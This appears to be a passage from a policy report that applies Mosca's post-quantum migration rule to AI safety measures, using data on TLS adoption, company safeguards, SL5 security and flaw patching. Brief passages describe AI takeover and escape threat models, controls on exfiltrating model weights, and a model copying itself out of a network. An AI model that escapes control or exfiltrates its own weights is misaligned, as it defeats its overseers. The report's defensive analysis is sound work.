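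Old hardware can delay a migration even when the software is ready. Some Intel and AMD processors can sign a statement about the program they are running, which lets a customer check a rented computer remotely. The keys behind those signatures are vulnerable to quantum computers. In *A Cryptography Engineer's Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines*, Valsorda (2026) had heard of no progress on replacing them and thought the new hardware might not arrive in time, so he had to reassess a whole project.

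Equipment that an organization doesn't control can also slow its migration. In 2018 Google and Cloudflare tested a post-quantum key exchange whose longer keys made a browser's opening message too large for one network packet. The TLS standard allows this, but some firewalls and other devices along the route had never received such a message and dropped the connection. Cloudflare estimates that Chrome could have begun its rollout five years earlier without this problem.

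Many organisations don't know where they use cryptography. In 2023 Cloudflare asked every engineering team to stop its other work, list the data and connections its products protected, and upgrade their cryptography. This was by far the largest job in the company's move to post-quantum cryptography, although most of the upgrades were simple and many teams found that routine updates had already made them. Cloudflare advises against completing a full inventory before changing anything, because a team that has just worked out how to upgrade a system can usually do it immediately.

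Disputes over standards can be long even when little is at stake technically. Valsorda maintains age, a program for encrypting files, and wanted to add a post-quantum option. He waited for a specification, which was held up until an IETF research group chose a label, a short string of text used in the calculation to keep keys for different purposes separate. The group took almost two years and didn't change the underlying designs. Valsorda partly blames his own decision to wait. The private key format for post-quantum signatures caused a similar argument. Nearly everyone agreed that a 32-byte seed was the best choice, but some suppliers had already created keys without keeping the seed, so the standard ended up with three formats.

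Finally, users often can't tell a weak method from a sound one until someone demonstrates an attack, and sometimes not for years afterwards. Apple accepted MD5 in certificates until 2013, according to the cryptographer David Wong, even though researchers had forged an MD5 certificate in 2008. But the harm from an update is obvious at once. Valenta and Guthrie admit in *Post-quantum authentication to origins is now supported* that Cloudflare put off updating the encryption library in one major service for four years because the old version seemed to work well. When engineers finally installed the update, a stricter check rejected some customers' certificates and caused an incident on 10 June 2026.

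### The fast case: post-quantum key exchange

Key exchange on the web avoids most of these obstacles. During the TLS handshake, which opens an encrypted connection, the browser lists the methods it supports and the server picks one. Either side can therefore add the new method without waiting for the other, so no migration cluster forms. The new method also adds little delay. In *Mind the Gap*, Wickramasinghe, Li and colleagues (2026) timed it on 328,290 domains and found a median added delay of zero milliseconds compared with the old one.

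Growth was rapid once the main browsers supported the new method. InfoQ (2025) reported that 29 percent of human traffic at Cloudflare used it at the start of 2025. heise online's *Cloudflare aims for full quantum security by 2029* put the share at over 65 percent by April 2026. These figures count requests, so they give most weight to popular sites and up-to-date browsers. Wickramasinghe and colleagues counted domains. Among the 684,494 domains that completed a modern TLS connection in every round of scans, the share using the new method by default rose from 31 percent in July 2025 to 49 percent in March 2026. The content networks Cloudflare and Fastly accounted for nearly 70 percent of the domains using it.

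In *Measuring Post-Quantum TLS Deployment Across UK Internet Sectors*, Loizou and Ghadafi (2026) tested the websites and mail servers of 4,665 British organisations on 30 June 2026. They found support for post-quantum TLS on 44 percent of the websites they could reach and 6.4 percent of the mail servers. Support varied greatly by host.

A third measurement covers connections between Cloudflare and its customers' own machines, called origin servers. These connections use the same algorithm, but each customer needs suitable software. *Automatic Key Exchange* (Ahmad, Jamal and Krivit) reports that support grew from 0.5 percent of origin servers in 2023 to 12.8 percent in 2026.

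| What the researchers counted | Who decides | Share with post-quantum key exchange | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains run by a hosting provider | Provider | Over 75% | Wickramasinghe and colleagues |
| Domains run by their owner | Owner | Under 10% | Wickramasinghe and colleagues |
| Origin servers behind Cloudflare | Mostly the owner | 12.8% | Ahmad and colleagues |
| British websites served by Cloudflare | Cloudflare | 95% | Loizou and Ghadafi |
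| British mail hosted by Google | Google | 100% | Loizou and Ghadafi |
| British mail hosted by Microsoft | Microsoft | 0% | Loizou and Ghadafi |

The migration has hardly started outside popular websites. *Empirical Assessment of Post-Quantum Cryptography Adoption Status in TLS* (2026) reports support on 9.1 percent of the web servers scanned, 0.6 percent of servers that deliver mail to users' inboxes, and 0.01 percent of those offering remote access to Windows desktops. On 43 percent of the connections, the server did not support TLS 1.3, which the new key exchange requires. Even the web's fast migration is unfinished, because browsers still accept the old method. But every connection that uses the new method is already protected against "harvest now, decrypt later".

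### Why signatures are slower

The same companies have made much less progress with post-quantum signatures. Neither Wickramasinghe and colleagues nor Loizou and Ghadafi found any on the public servers they scanned.

One reason is the size of the new signatures and public keys. A browser's first visit to Cloudflare's website involves five signatures and two public keys, most of them in the chain of certificates that proves the site's identity. Replacing them all with ML-DSA, NIST's main new signature method, would add about 15 kilobytes to the handshake, compared with a little over 2 kilobytes for key exchange. In an experiment with artificially enlarged certificates, Cloudflare found that 9 extra kilobytes would slow the handshake by about 15 percent, and that some software and network devices failed with certificate chains above 10 kilobytes. Chrome's developers want to keep the slowdown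 within 10 percent.

They have therefore chosen to redesign certificates. The Chrome team says in Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) that it has no immediate plan to accept post-quantum certificates of the current type. Under the new design, a certificate authority signs one value that covers a batch of perhaps millions of certificates, and each website sends a short proof that its certificate belongs to the batch. Google plans to add the first outside operators in early 2027 and open a new list of trusted authorities in the third quarter of that year.

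New signatures also bring no benefit until the last stage is complete, because a forger can still fool any browser that accepts the old kind. New key exchange protects each connection as soon as it is upgraded.

Post-quantum signatures arrived sooner on the connections between Cloudflare and its customers' origin servers. Cloudflare acts as the browser would on these connections, and a customer can set up a private certificate authority without asking browser makers or auditors. Connections also stay open for many requests, so the larger signatures add less overhead per request. Valenta and Guthrie announced support in 2026, with an option to stop trusting the old certificates. They do not say how many customers use it.

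### A public break, a deadline or central control?

A public break is a poor predictor of how fast a migration will go. Browsers took ten years to drop MD5 after it was broken and nine to drop TLS 1.0, whereas post-quantum key exchange spread before anyone had a quantum computer capable of breaking the older key exchange. The quick removal of SSL 3.0 in 2014 and 2015 suggests that a break can speed up the final stage of a migration, when a replacement is already in place and a few browser makers can act on their own.

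Deadlines worked when the people setting them could also stop accepting the old method. Browser makers could do that with SHA-1 and largely kept to their dates, while federal agencies missed NIST's. National deadlines for post-quantum cryptography have so far had little visible effect. Wickramasinghe and colleagues found average adoption of 32 percent in countries aiming for 2030 or 2031 and 46 percent in those with later targets. The gap nearly disappeared when they compared only owner-managed sites, or only sites on Cloudflare, so it mostly reflects where each country's websites are hosted. None of the deadlines has passed yet, and most of the guidance is advisory. The United States and Australia, which have binding rules for government and critical systems, had the highest adoption among ordinary sites, but those rules don't apply to most of the sites in the sample.

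Central control is the best-supported explanation for why some migrations were faster than others. Loizou and Ghadafi built statistical models to distinguish websites with the new key exchange from those without it. Given one of each, a model using only the hosting provider correctly identified the site with the new key exchange about 96 percent of the time. A model using only the organisation's sector did so 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

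Large providers also employ more cryptographers than most website owners, so expertise could explain part of this result. Control over server configuration seems to matter too, apart from expertise. All 242 of the British organisations whose mail Google hosted had post-quantum key exchange, but only 12 of the 176 websites on its infrastructure did, probably because many of those customers configure their own servers.

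A provider that controls a service can also delay migration for all its customers. Microsoft hosted mail for 1,714 of the organisations, and none of them had the new method. Microsoft could move them all with one decision, but until it does, a customer that wants to migrate has to change provider. Even the firms that control the web moved quickly only when the replacement added little overhead and was compatible with what they already ran, as the slow progress on signatures shows.

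### Does cryptographic agility help?

Cryptographic agility is the ability to switch cryptographic algorithms or implementations without disrupting the systems that use them. Engineers often recommend it to shorten future migrations. Rameshan and Messmer point out that people use the term for several abilities, such as negotiating a method with another computer, replacing an algorithm inside a program, or letting an administrator set the policy without involving the developers. A system may have one of these abilities without the others.

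One paper examined six widely used interfaces through which programs call cryptographic functions, and found that all six require the programmer to name a particular algorithm when creating a key. None lets an administrator set the algorithm by policy, and none can convert an existing key to a new one. To switch algorithms, an organisation using them would have to find and change every place in its code that creates a key, then replace the old keys.

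The evidence that agility saves time is mixed. TLS negotiation helped post-quantum key exchange spread because browsers and servers could upgrade separately. But origin servers can use the same negotiation, and only about one in eight supports the new method. The slow replacement of SHA-1 also weakens the case for agility. The swap itself was easy, but Rameshan and Messmer blame the delay on the work of finding, modifying, testing and redeploying each program. Neither they nor Loebenberger and colleagues measure how much time an agile design saves in practice.

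Agility seems to help most when someone uses it on the owners' behalf. Cloudflare now tests its customers' origin servers every day and automatically chooses the strongest key exchange each one supports, trying it on a small share of traffic first. Ahmad and colleagues say this has given hundreds of thousands of domains post-quantum connections without anyone having to configure them. Owners whose server software doesn't support post-quantum key exchange still have to upgrade it.

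## How does the rule translate to AI?

The browser makers who dropped SHA-1 knew which method they were replacing, what would replace it, and what an attacker could do with a collision. Few AI safety problems are that well defined, so Mosca's inequality needs some changes to apply to them. No one appears to have published an application of the rule, by name, to AI safety measures. The version below takes the idea of an adaptation buffer from the policy researcher Helen Toner, and its account of what safety measures do from research on societal adaptation. The inequalities connecting these to Mosca's rule are new to this report, as is the meaning of *x*. Most of the numbers only illustrate the arithmetic.

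### One capability and one safety measure

AI risk as a whole has no single *y* or *z*. A bank might install a better filter for fraudulent email in weeks, while a country might need a decade to replace the control systems in its power stations. The AI systems that threaten each of them may also arrive years apart. The rule therefore has to be applied to one dangerous capability and one safety measure at a time. A dangerous capability is a specific ability of an AI system, such as finding and exploiting software flaws unaided, that could cause severe harm without the safety measure. The measure may be technical, organisational or legal.

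Averaging over many pairs would hide the ones that matter. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes this point about safety scores in general: a total can rise while protection in one critical place stays inadequate.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to define a pair. It traces harm through five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, one of them uses it harmfully, an initial harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. In the paper's example, a criminal uses a model to write convincing emails to a company's staff. The initial harm occurs when the criminal gets into the company's files. If the company makes weapons and the criminal sells the files to a foreign government, people may eventually die.

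Safety measures can act before any of these steps. Changes to the model, or to who may use it, act before the first two. Bernardi and colleagues call the other measures societal adaptation, which reduces the expected harm from a capability that has already spread to a given extent. The company can make staff contact details harder to find (avoidance), train staff to recognise the emails (defence), or keep misleading documents on its servers so that stolen files are worth less (remedy).

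In Mosca's terms, each of these adaptations has its own migration time, *y*, while changes to the model or its release mostly affect when the threat arrives. The adaptations also have different deadlines. Staff training has to be effective before the first email arrives, but a compensation fund for victims could open some weeks after an attack and still provide most of its benefit.

The pair also needs a definition of "complete". A forger can't use SHA-1 collisions against a browser that has stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates, but staff training only makes a break-in less likely. Whoever applies the rule therefore has to choose a level of protection, such as nine in ten hospitals having fixed a certain flaw, and measure *y* up to that point.

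### First appearance and wide availability

AI capabilities are likely to spread faster than early quantum computers, because the cost of reproducing them falls quickly. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* builds a strategy on this pattern. Governments can track the few companies able to train the most advanced model at any moment, but restricting a fixed level of ability, such as enough skill to help a novice attack a power grid, gets harder every year because more people can afford it. Toner says that a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. Toner argues that trying to prevent this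 spread indefinitely would be invasive and ineffective, so society should prepare during the delay before an ability spreads, which Toner calls an adaptation buffer.

Let *z* be the time from now until a capability first appears in a leading model, and *b* the time from then until it is widely available. An ordinary criminal can use the capability in an attack after *z* + *b*. A government that steals the model, or an insider at the company that built it, can do so after a time closer to *z*. Each kind of attacker therefore needs a separate arrival time, as in Mosca's risk assessment.

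The buffer can be roughly measured. The British government's AI Security Institute tests how well models carry out cyberattacks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best models anyone can download trailed the best private ones by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026.

An average lag is a poor guide to any single case. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's Llama leaked online a week after the company began giving it to researchers on request. Toner raises a worse possibility, that someone discovers a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. The capability would then be widely available on the day it first appeared, and *b* would be zero.

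Toner's argument covers only misuse. If the danger is that a system escapes its developers' control, the buffer gives no protection, because the leading model is itself the threat, perhaps before anyone outside the company has used it. Even *z* may be too late. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The date of AI Takeover* argues that the chance to prevent a takeover can pass years before the takeover happens. In one of its examples, a superhuman system is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it with human aims and other developers will soon build their own. The deadline for this threat is the last date on which people could still change the outcome, and they may not recognise it at the time.

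Bernardi and colleagues extend the idea of adaptation to a more gradual loss of control, in which institutions hand over one kind of decision after another to AI. They suggest measures such as requiring human approval for high-stakes decisions. No single model release marks the start of this process, so anyone applying the rule would have to choose a level of dependence on AI and estimate when society will reach it.

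### Starting now or waiting for the capability

Suppose work on a safety measure starts today and takes *y*. The capability becomes widely available in *z* + *b*, so the measure is late if

*y* > *z* + *b*

Now suppose everyone waits until a leading model shows the capability. Work starts at *z* and finishes at *z* + *y*, while wide availability still comes at *z* + *b*. Since *z* is on both sides, it cancels, and the measure is late if

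*y* > *b*

Suppose a water company needs 15 months to replace the software its engineers use to control pumps remotely. A leading model will be able to break into that software in 12 months, and models that anyone can download will be able to do so 6 months later. If the company starts today, it will finish 3 months before the downloadable models can break in. If it waits for the leading model, it will finish 9 months after they can. The difference between the two results is always *z*, which here is the 12 months the company waited.

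Waiting appeals to people who distrust forecasts because the second condition doesn't contain *z*, but it works only for measures that fit inside the buffer. Browser makers could have removed SSL 3.0 within a buffer of 4 to 7 months, but only because a replacement was already in use. For any measure that takes longer than the buffer, someone has to commit money before the capability exists, based on a forecast that may be wrong.

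Many organisations will start somewhere between these two dates. If *w* is the warning time, meaning how long before the capability's first appearance work begins, the measure is late if

*y* > *b* + *w*

Starting today makes *w* equal to *z*, and waiting until the capability arrives makes it zero. It can also be negative, because a developer may have a capable model for months before telling anyone. A hospital that first learns of the capability from that disclosure has less than the full buffer left.

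Toner proposes two ways to lengthen the buffer, which correspond to *b* and *w*. Developers can keep their most advanced models private for a time, which delays the release of open equivalents. Researchers can get better at predicting specific capabilities, for example through trials that measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a biological weapon. Toner counts the buffer from when a clear forecast exists, which may be before the capability first appears, and judged that it had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. Keeping *w* separate is useful because only those who hold a model can delay its release, while an outside laboratory with a good test can add to everyone's warning time.

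A longer buffer helps only the organisations that use it to prepare. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of organisations access to Mythos, its most capable model for cyber work, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) support giving defenders a head start, but point out that the partners are among the best-equipped organisations in the software industry. Hospitals, water utilities and port authorities often lack the staff to turn access to a model into working defences. If a hospital hasn't started by the end of the buffer, its *y* is as long as it was at the beginning. Ee and Kraprayoon compare the risk to the end of China's "zero Covid" policy. China had kept the virus out for about two years, but its vaccines were less potent than the Western mRNA ones and few of its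 most vulnerable old people had taken them, and a wave of deaths followed when the policy ended.

Delay also has downsides that the inequality leaves out. Ee and Kraprayoon list slower access to useful products, less outside scrutiny of what developers say about their models, and a wider gap between those with access and those without.

### What stays exposed after the work is finished?

Both conditions assume that the danger ends when the measure is complete. Mosca's *x* covers the cases where it doesn't, and the AI equivalent is exposure time: how long something that people release, record or install today stays open to harm, with nobody able to recall or repair it. Adding it to *y*, as Mosca does, turns the two conditions into

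*x* + *y* > *z* + *b*, if work starts now

*x* + *y* > *b*, if work waits for the capability

With a start today, the slack is *z* + *b* − (*x* + *y*).

For some measures *x* is zero, and the rule reduces to the simpler conditions above. For example, when a model runs only on its developer's computers, a new filter checks every request from the day it is switched on, and no unfiltered copy remains elsewhere. Software that updates itself comes close to this, because each repair reaches nearly all users within days.

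**Recorded data** is the nearest match to Mosca's original case, except that AI may make the copied traffic readable before a quantum computer does. On 2 December 2026, US agencies said that discoveries by AI companies affected some cryptographic systems in use, but they saw no immediate, widespread threat, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Urge Post-Quantum Shift as AI Advances Affect Cryptography* (2026). Security experts quoted in Alspach's *Why AI Could Threaten Encryption Before Quantum Computing* (2026) thought AI might expose weaknesses well before a large enough quantum computer exists. The shelf life of a medical record is the same in either case, but its owner should set the threat arrival time by whichever attack is likely to come sooner.

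Anonymous writing also has a shelf life, and an attacker doesn't have to intercept it. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes how language models can use people's posts to link their pseudonymous accounts to each other or to their real identities. The method needs only publicly available models and standard online services. According to the paper, AI companies probably couldn't block it, because each step looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking. The threat has already arrived, so the time left is zero and any positive *x* violates the inequality. A whistleblower who posted under one username for years and needs to stay anonymous for another ten is exposed for all ten. Deleting the posts may not help if someone has kept a copy.

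**Installed equipment** also fits the rule well. Here *x* is the equipment's remaining service life, as with signature keys built into machines. Ee and Kraprayoon give the example of Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws, and note that affected hardware can stay in service for decades. Engineers once built control systems for closed sites, where they could work out the risks in advance. Aspen Digital's *End of life technology* explains that connecting such systems to networks changed this, because attackers keep learning after installation.

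Unlike the owner of stolen data, the owner of a machine can shorten *x* by replacing the machine early or disconnecting it. In a fact sheet, the American and British security agencies CISA, FBI and NCSC urge organisations to manage devices that connect their networks to the internet once manufacturers stop supporting them. A binding directive already requires US federal civilian agencies to do this.

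**Released model weights** are the hardest case. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. AISI points out that after a developer publishes them, users can remove safeguards and share copies, which leaves a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Theft has much the same effect. If *x* is treated as unlimited, as seems natural here, it exceeds every finite arrival time, so the measure is late whatever the values of *y*, *z* and *b*. The rule then could not help anyone set priorities, because it would give the same result whether a model could become dangerous next month or in thirty years, and whether a measure takes a week or a decade.

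The value of *x* depends largely on the safety measure in the pair. If the measure is training a model to refuse harmful requests, *x* is unlimited, because copies without that training will circulate for as long as people keep them. But *x* is zero if the measure is repairing a flaw in a hospital's software, because those copies can no longer exploit the flaw once the repair is complete.

A release can also be counted as a change to *b*. If other developers would have published an equally capable model six months later, the release shortened the buffer by six months, and the rule can use that figure. This works less well if no other developer was close to publishing such a model. If no outside defence is likely to succeed, the decision is whether to publish the weights at all, which the inequality cannot settle.

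The table applies the first condition to five invented cases, in years. For most of them the capability becomes widely available in two years.

| What is exposed | Safety measure | *x* | *y* | *z* + *b* | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model on its developer's computers | Filter on requests | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Hospital software | Repairing a flaw | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Pump controllers that cannot be updated | Buying only updatable ones | 20 | 3 | 2 | −21 |
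| A whistleblower's posts | Changing how sources publish | 10 | 1 | 0 | −11 |
| Published model weights | Training models to refuse | unlimited | 1 | 2 | always late |

The pump controllers have a worse result than the posts, but their owner has more options. Disconnecting the old machines from outside networks would reduce *x* to almost zero for attacks over the internet, though engineers would have to go out and adjust the pumps by hand.

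### The nearest published comparisons

Other writers have compared the pace of AI with the pace of precautions without using Mosca's rule. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, starts from the observation that safety progress takes time and that developers may not have enough time at each stage. Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI may create problems faster than society can put solutions in place. They describe adaptation as a repeating cycle in which people identify and assess a risk, choose a response, carry it out and check whether it worked. An organisation that has studied the risk and chosen a response before a capability appears only has to fit carrying out and checking that response into the buffer, rather than the whole cycle.

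Their historical examples suggest that the cycle can be slow. Society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Road deaths started to fall only around 1970, according to *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language account of the same research, and kept falling even as the number of vehicles grew. Seatbelts, airbags, speed limits and drink-driving laws came late by Mosca's standard but still saved many lives. A late measure is worth much less if the harm is permanent, and Bernardi and colleagues think even a temporary failure to act could make some harms from AI irreversible.

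How quickly societies could adapt to AI is largely unknown. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls current efforts to build resilience "uneven and largely untested". *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes a way to measure such resilience that starts by defining the outcome and the capacities that might produce it.

Sienicki and Sienicki come closest to an inequality like Mosca's. They call the problem control lag and write it as

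τ(capability) < τ(response)

The left side of the inequality is the typical time between important changes to the AI systems in use. The right side is the time people need to assess such a change and put an adequate response in place. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that the inequality does not show that safeguards are failing or that the gap between capability and control is widening. Existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, and a developer can postpone a release until the response is ready.

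Their condition compares response time with the interval between changes, while the buffer condition compares it with the deadline for each change, so the two can give opposite results. Suppose important changes come every 4 months, each response takes 6 months and the buffer is 12 months. There is control lag because responses take longer than the interval between changes, but each response is still ready six months before wide availability, provided people can work on two at once. If changes come every 24 months, responses take 18 and the buffer is 6, there is no control lag, but anyone who waits for the capability to appear before starting a response will finish a year after it becomes widely available.

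Sienicki and Sienicki also write the gap between capability and control as a subtraction, but they treat it as shorthand because nobody has a common scale for the two. Comparing times avoids that difficulty, since *y* and *b* are both in months. It doesn't avoid their objection about adequacy, because a safety measure can be finished on time and still fail to stop the attack.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) quantifies a similar comparison for a single AI company. In Gan's model, a regulator caps the monthly chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI, and also limits how far the company may fall behind its normal schedule, so that a rival does not overtake it. Without safety research, the final AI model in the scenario would carry about 57 times the permitted risk, so the research has to halve the risk about 5.8 times. Each halving takes about 2.9 months if the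 company devotes all its computing power to safety, so the work needs at least 17.2 months. The company has 30 months, which includes 18 months at full speed and a permitted delay of 12 months.

In Mosca's terms, *y* is at least 17.2 months and the deadline is 30, which leaves at most 12.8 months of slack. The true slack is smaller because the company also needs computing power to build the model. Gan fitted the scenario to the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than to measurements. The result also depends heavily on how productive safety research is. If it is half as productive as the scenario assumes, the minimum *y* rises to about 34 months, and the company cannot keep both promises however it divides its computing power.

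## How long do AI safety measures take to put in place?

Gan's minimum of 17.2 months for a company's safety research came from a model. Dated records of several real safety measures show actual values of *y*. Anthropic took 20 months to introduce one set of safeguards. Suppliers of synthetic DNA have been working on screening orders for about 20 years and have not finished.

The times below run from the first written commitment, proposal or warning to the day the measure took effect. As with SHA-1, this gives an upper limit on *y*. For unfinished measures, the time so far is a lower limit on the total time.

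### Safeguards inside one company

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties the protections around a model to what the model can do. It defines a series of AI Safety Levels. The third, ASL-3, combines deployment measures meant to stop people from using a model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons with security measures meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing the model's weights. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates the first version, which already described ASL-3, to 19 September 2023. Twenty months later, on 22 May 2025, the company announced that the protections were in place for a new model, Claude Opus 4 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*).

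The main deployment measure was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers in real time and block those that would help with such weapons. Anthropic also lists more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. Another control limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. A leading model's weights take up terabytes. At an assumed rate of one megabyte per second, copying out a single terabyte would take about 12 days, which would give security staff time to notice.

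For most of those 20 months, Anthropic had no model that needed ASL-3. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, came out in February 2025, three months before the activation. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), that model did not require ASL-3, but the company decided to prepare for later models that might. Three months is too short for *y*, because Anthropic's researchers had already built and tested a version of the classifiers by February. The value of *y* is therefore between 3 and 20 months.

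Anthropic activated the protections before it had determined whether Opus 4 needed them, which allowed it to test and adjust them without already facing a known danger.

It is less clear how complete the work was. Anthropic called its limits on outgoing data preliminary and expected people to find new ways around the classifiers. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on 14 May, eight days before the activation, also removed some insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. When a company writes its own standard, the end date of *y* depends partly on what it counts as finished.

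OpenAI is a similar case. It published the first version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, promising not to release models whose risk stayed above "medium" after safeguards. Nineteen months later, on 17 July 2025, it launched ChatGPT agent, the first product it treated as having "High" capability in biology, with classifiers, monitoring and other safeguards for that level. OpenAI too acted as a precaution, without firm evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm.

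The two figures are close, but they aren't independent measurements of how long such work takes. Both companies were guarding against the same misuse with similar methods, and both finished when their models approached the danger level. If models had improved more slowly, the companies would probably have taken longer to do the same amount of work, because they would have spent more time waiting.

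### Security against state-level theft

ASL-3 doesn't cover the attackers with the most resources. In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, published a blueprint for protecting model weights. Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes how RAND's researchers mapped 38 ways of attacking a developer and estimated how feasible each one was. From this they derived five security levels (SL), each defined by the strongest attacker a developer should be able to keep out:

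- SL1: amateurs
- SL2: professionals looking for easy targets
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders
- SL4: the ordinary operations of leading state agencies
- SL5: the top-priority operations of the most capable states

SL5 is a demanding target. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack it must withstand as comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion, using methods years ahead of public knowledge. In *Security* (2025), Thiergart informally estimated that most developers were finishing SL2 or starting SL3 in May 2025.

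The standard is a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from the main AI companies. It aims for developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. This divides *y* into a long preparation, which can begin before anyone is sure that SL5 is necessary, and a short activation. The draft covers only measures that need planning years ahead. A company that may need them in 2028 has to start on them in 2026, even if it later decides not to use them.

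The planned time is about two to four years, counted from the draft's publication in March 2026. The introduction describes the lead times only as "years", which is too vague to show whether 2028 is achievable. The task force's leader said in the 2025 talk that the effort was probably about three years late.

SL5 also has a stricter deadline than most safety measures, because a state that steals a model's weights doesn't have to wait for the buffer to pass. A developer would therefore have to decide to adopt SL5 at least six months before training the model that needs it.

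The slow measures are mostly physical. Buildings are one example, because everything connected to the protected network has to be in rooms built to the standard for American intelligence facilities. These rooms have no windows, are shielded against radio signals, and have double doors that let one person through at a time. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that including such features from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding them later, which is sometimes impossible. Companies are building data centres at a record rate, and each one finished without these features adds to the number that will stay exposed.

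Chips may take even longer. The standard calls for AI processors that protect their own memory even when an attacker controls the rest of the computer. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor for part of this protection, and commercial makers don't design against physical attacks. A developer has to persuade the manufacturer to include these protections before the design goes to the factory, wait for the new generation, and then buy and install it.

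**Staff vetting** could be the slowest item if it needs a new law. The draft sets out five tiers of checks and requires two cleared people in the protected rooms at all times. But private employers can't investigate people the way a government can, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private checks are enough. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart called the US government's clearance process too slow for the industry. Another drawback is that many of the industry's engineers are not US citizens.

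Nobody yet knows how to meet parts of SL5. Text, images or code entering the protected network might contain material designed to corrupt a model or make it misbehave, and nobody can reliably detect such material when a skilled attacker has disguised it. Thiergart and colleagues say that solving this problem requires breakthroughs. They also don't know whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand an attack by a state. If they can't, staff would have to carry large transfers on physical media, which might rule out training one model across several sites. The draft also has no measures specific to an AI system that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the network. For all of these problems, *y* includes research of unknown length.

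Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, reaches a similar conclusion about buildings: no existing facility can both make full use of a leading model and defend it against the most capable states. Nevo proposes a government programme that would start with pilot sites and move to full-scale construction later, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic and says developers can build SL5 facilities now with proven technology. However, these facilities would only run finished models, with fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. The task force wants to protect the training and research that produce a model, and RAND's facilities avoid much of that difficulty.

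RAND's next step towards SL5 is still detailed design and prototyping, so there is no record of how long SL5 takes to achieve. Official guidance is also at an early stage. NIST was taking comments on a draft about AI data centre security until 25 September 2026, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the task force, thinks developers will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5 if they stay on their present course.

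### Repairing the flaws that AI finds

Project Glasswing, which gives defenders early use of Anthropic's Mythos model, has produced an unusually detailed public record of a safety measure in progress. Its open-source part covers software that anyone may use and that volunteers often maintain. A model finds a possible flaw, and an outside security firm often checks it. Someone then reports it to the maintainers, who write and release a patch. The patch protects users only after they install it, so *y* includes the time until installation, but the project's figures only cover the steps up to release.

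The figures for May come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) and a notice from the security project Openwall (2026), which quoted the public dashboard. The later figures come from the same dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects receiving reports | 281 | 680 |
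| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

The low share partly reflects new reports, which maintainers have had little time to deal with. But patches for older reports were slow as well. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of the 1,596 reports made by then (61 percent) would still have had no known patch on 2 November, at least 164 days later. The software industry's convention is to publish the details of a flaw 90 days after it is reported.

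Some of those 967 never needed a patch. Maintainers had asked to receive many reports unchecked, including 1,129 of the reports sent by May. Anthropic also misses some patches that maintainers release without announcing them. The delay for real flaws is therefore shorter than these figures suggest, though nobody can calculate it from the published totals.

In May, Anthropic said serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, but by then maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 reported to them. The average probably covers only finished repairs, and maintainers tend to finish the easiest ones first. That makes it a poor estimate of how long a flaw stays open, though it is a reasonable estimate of how long a maintainer needs once work begins.

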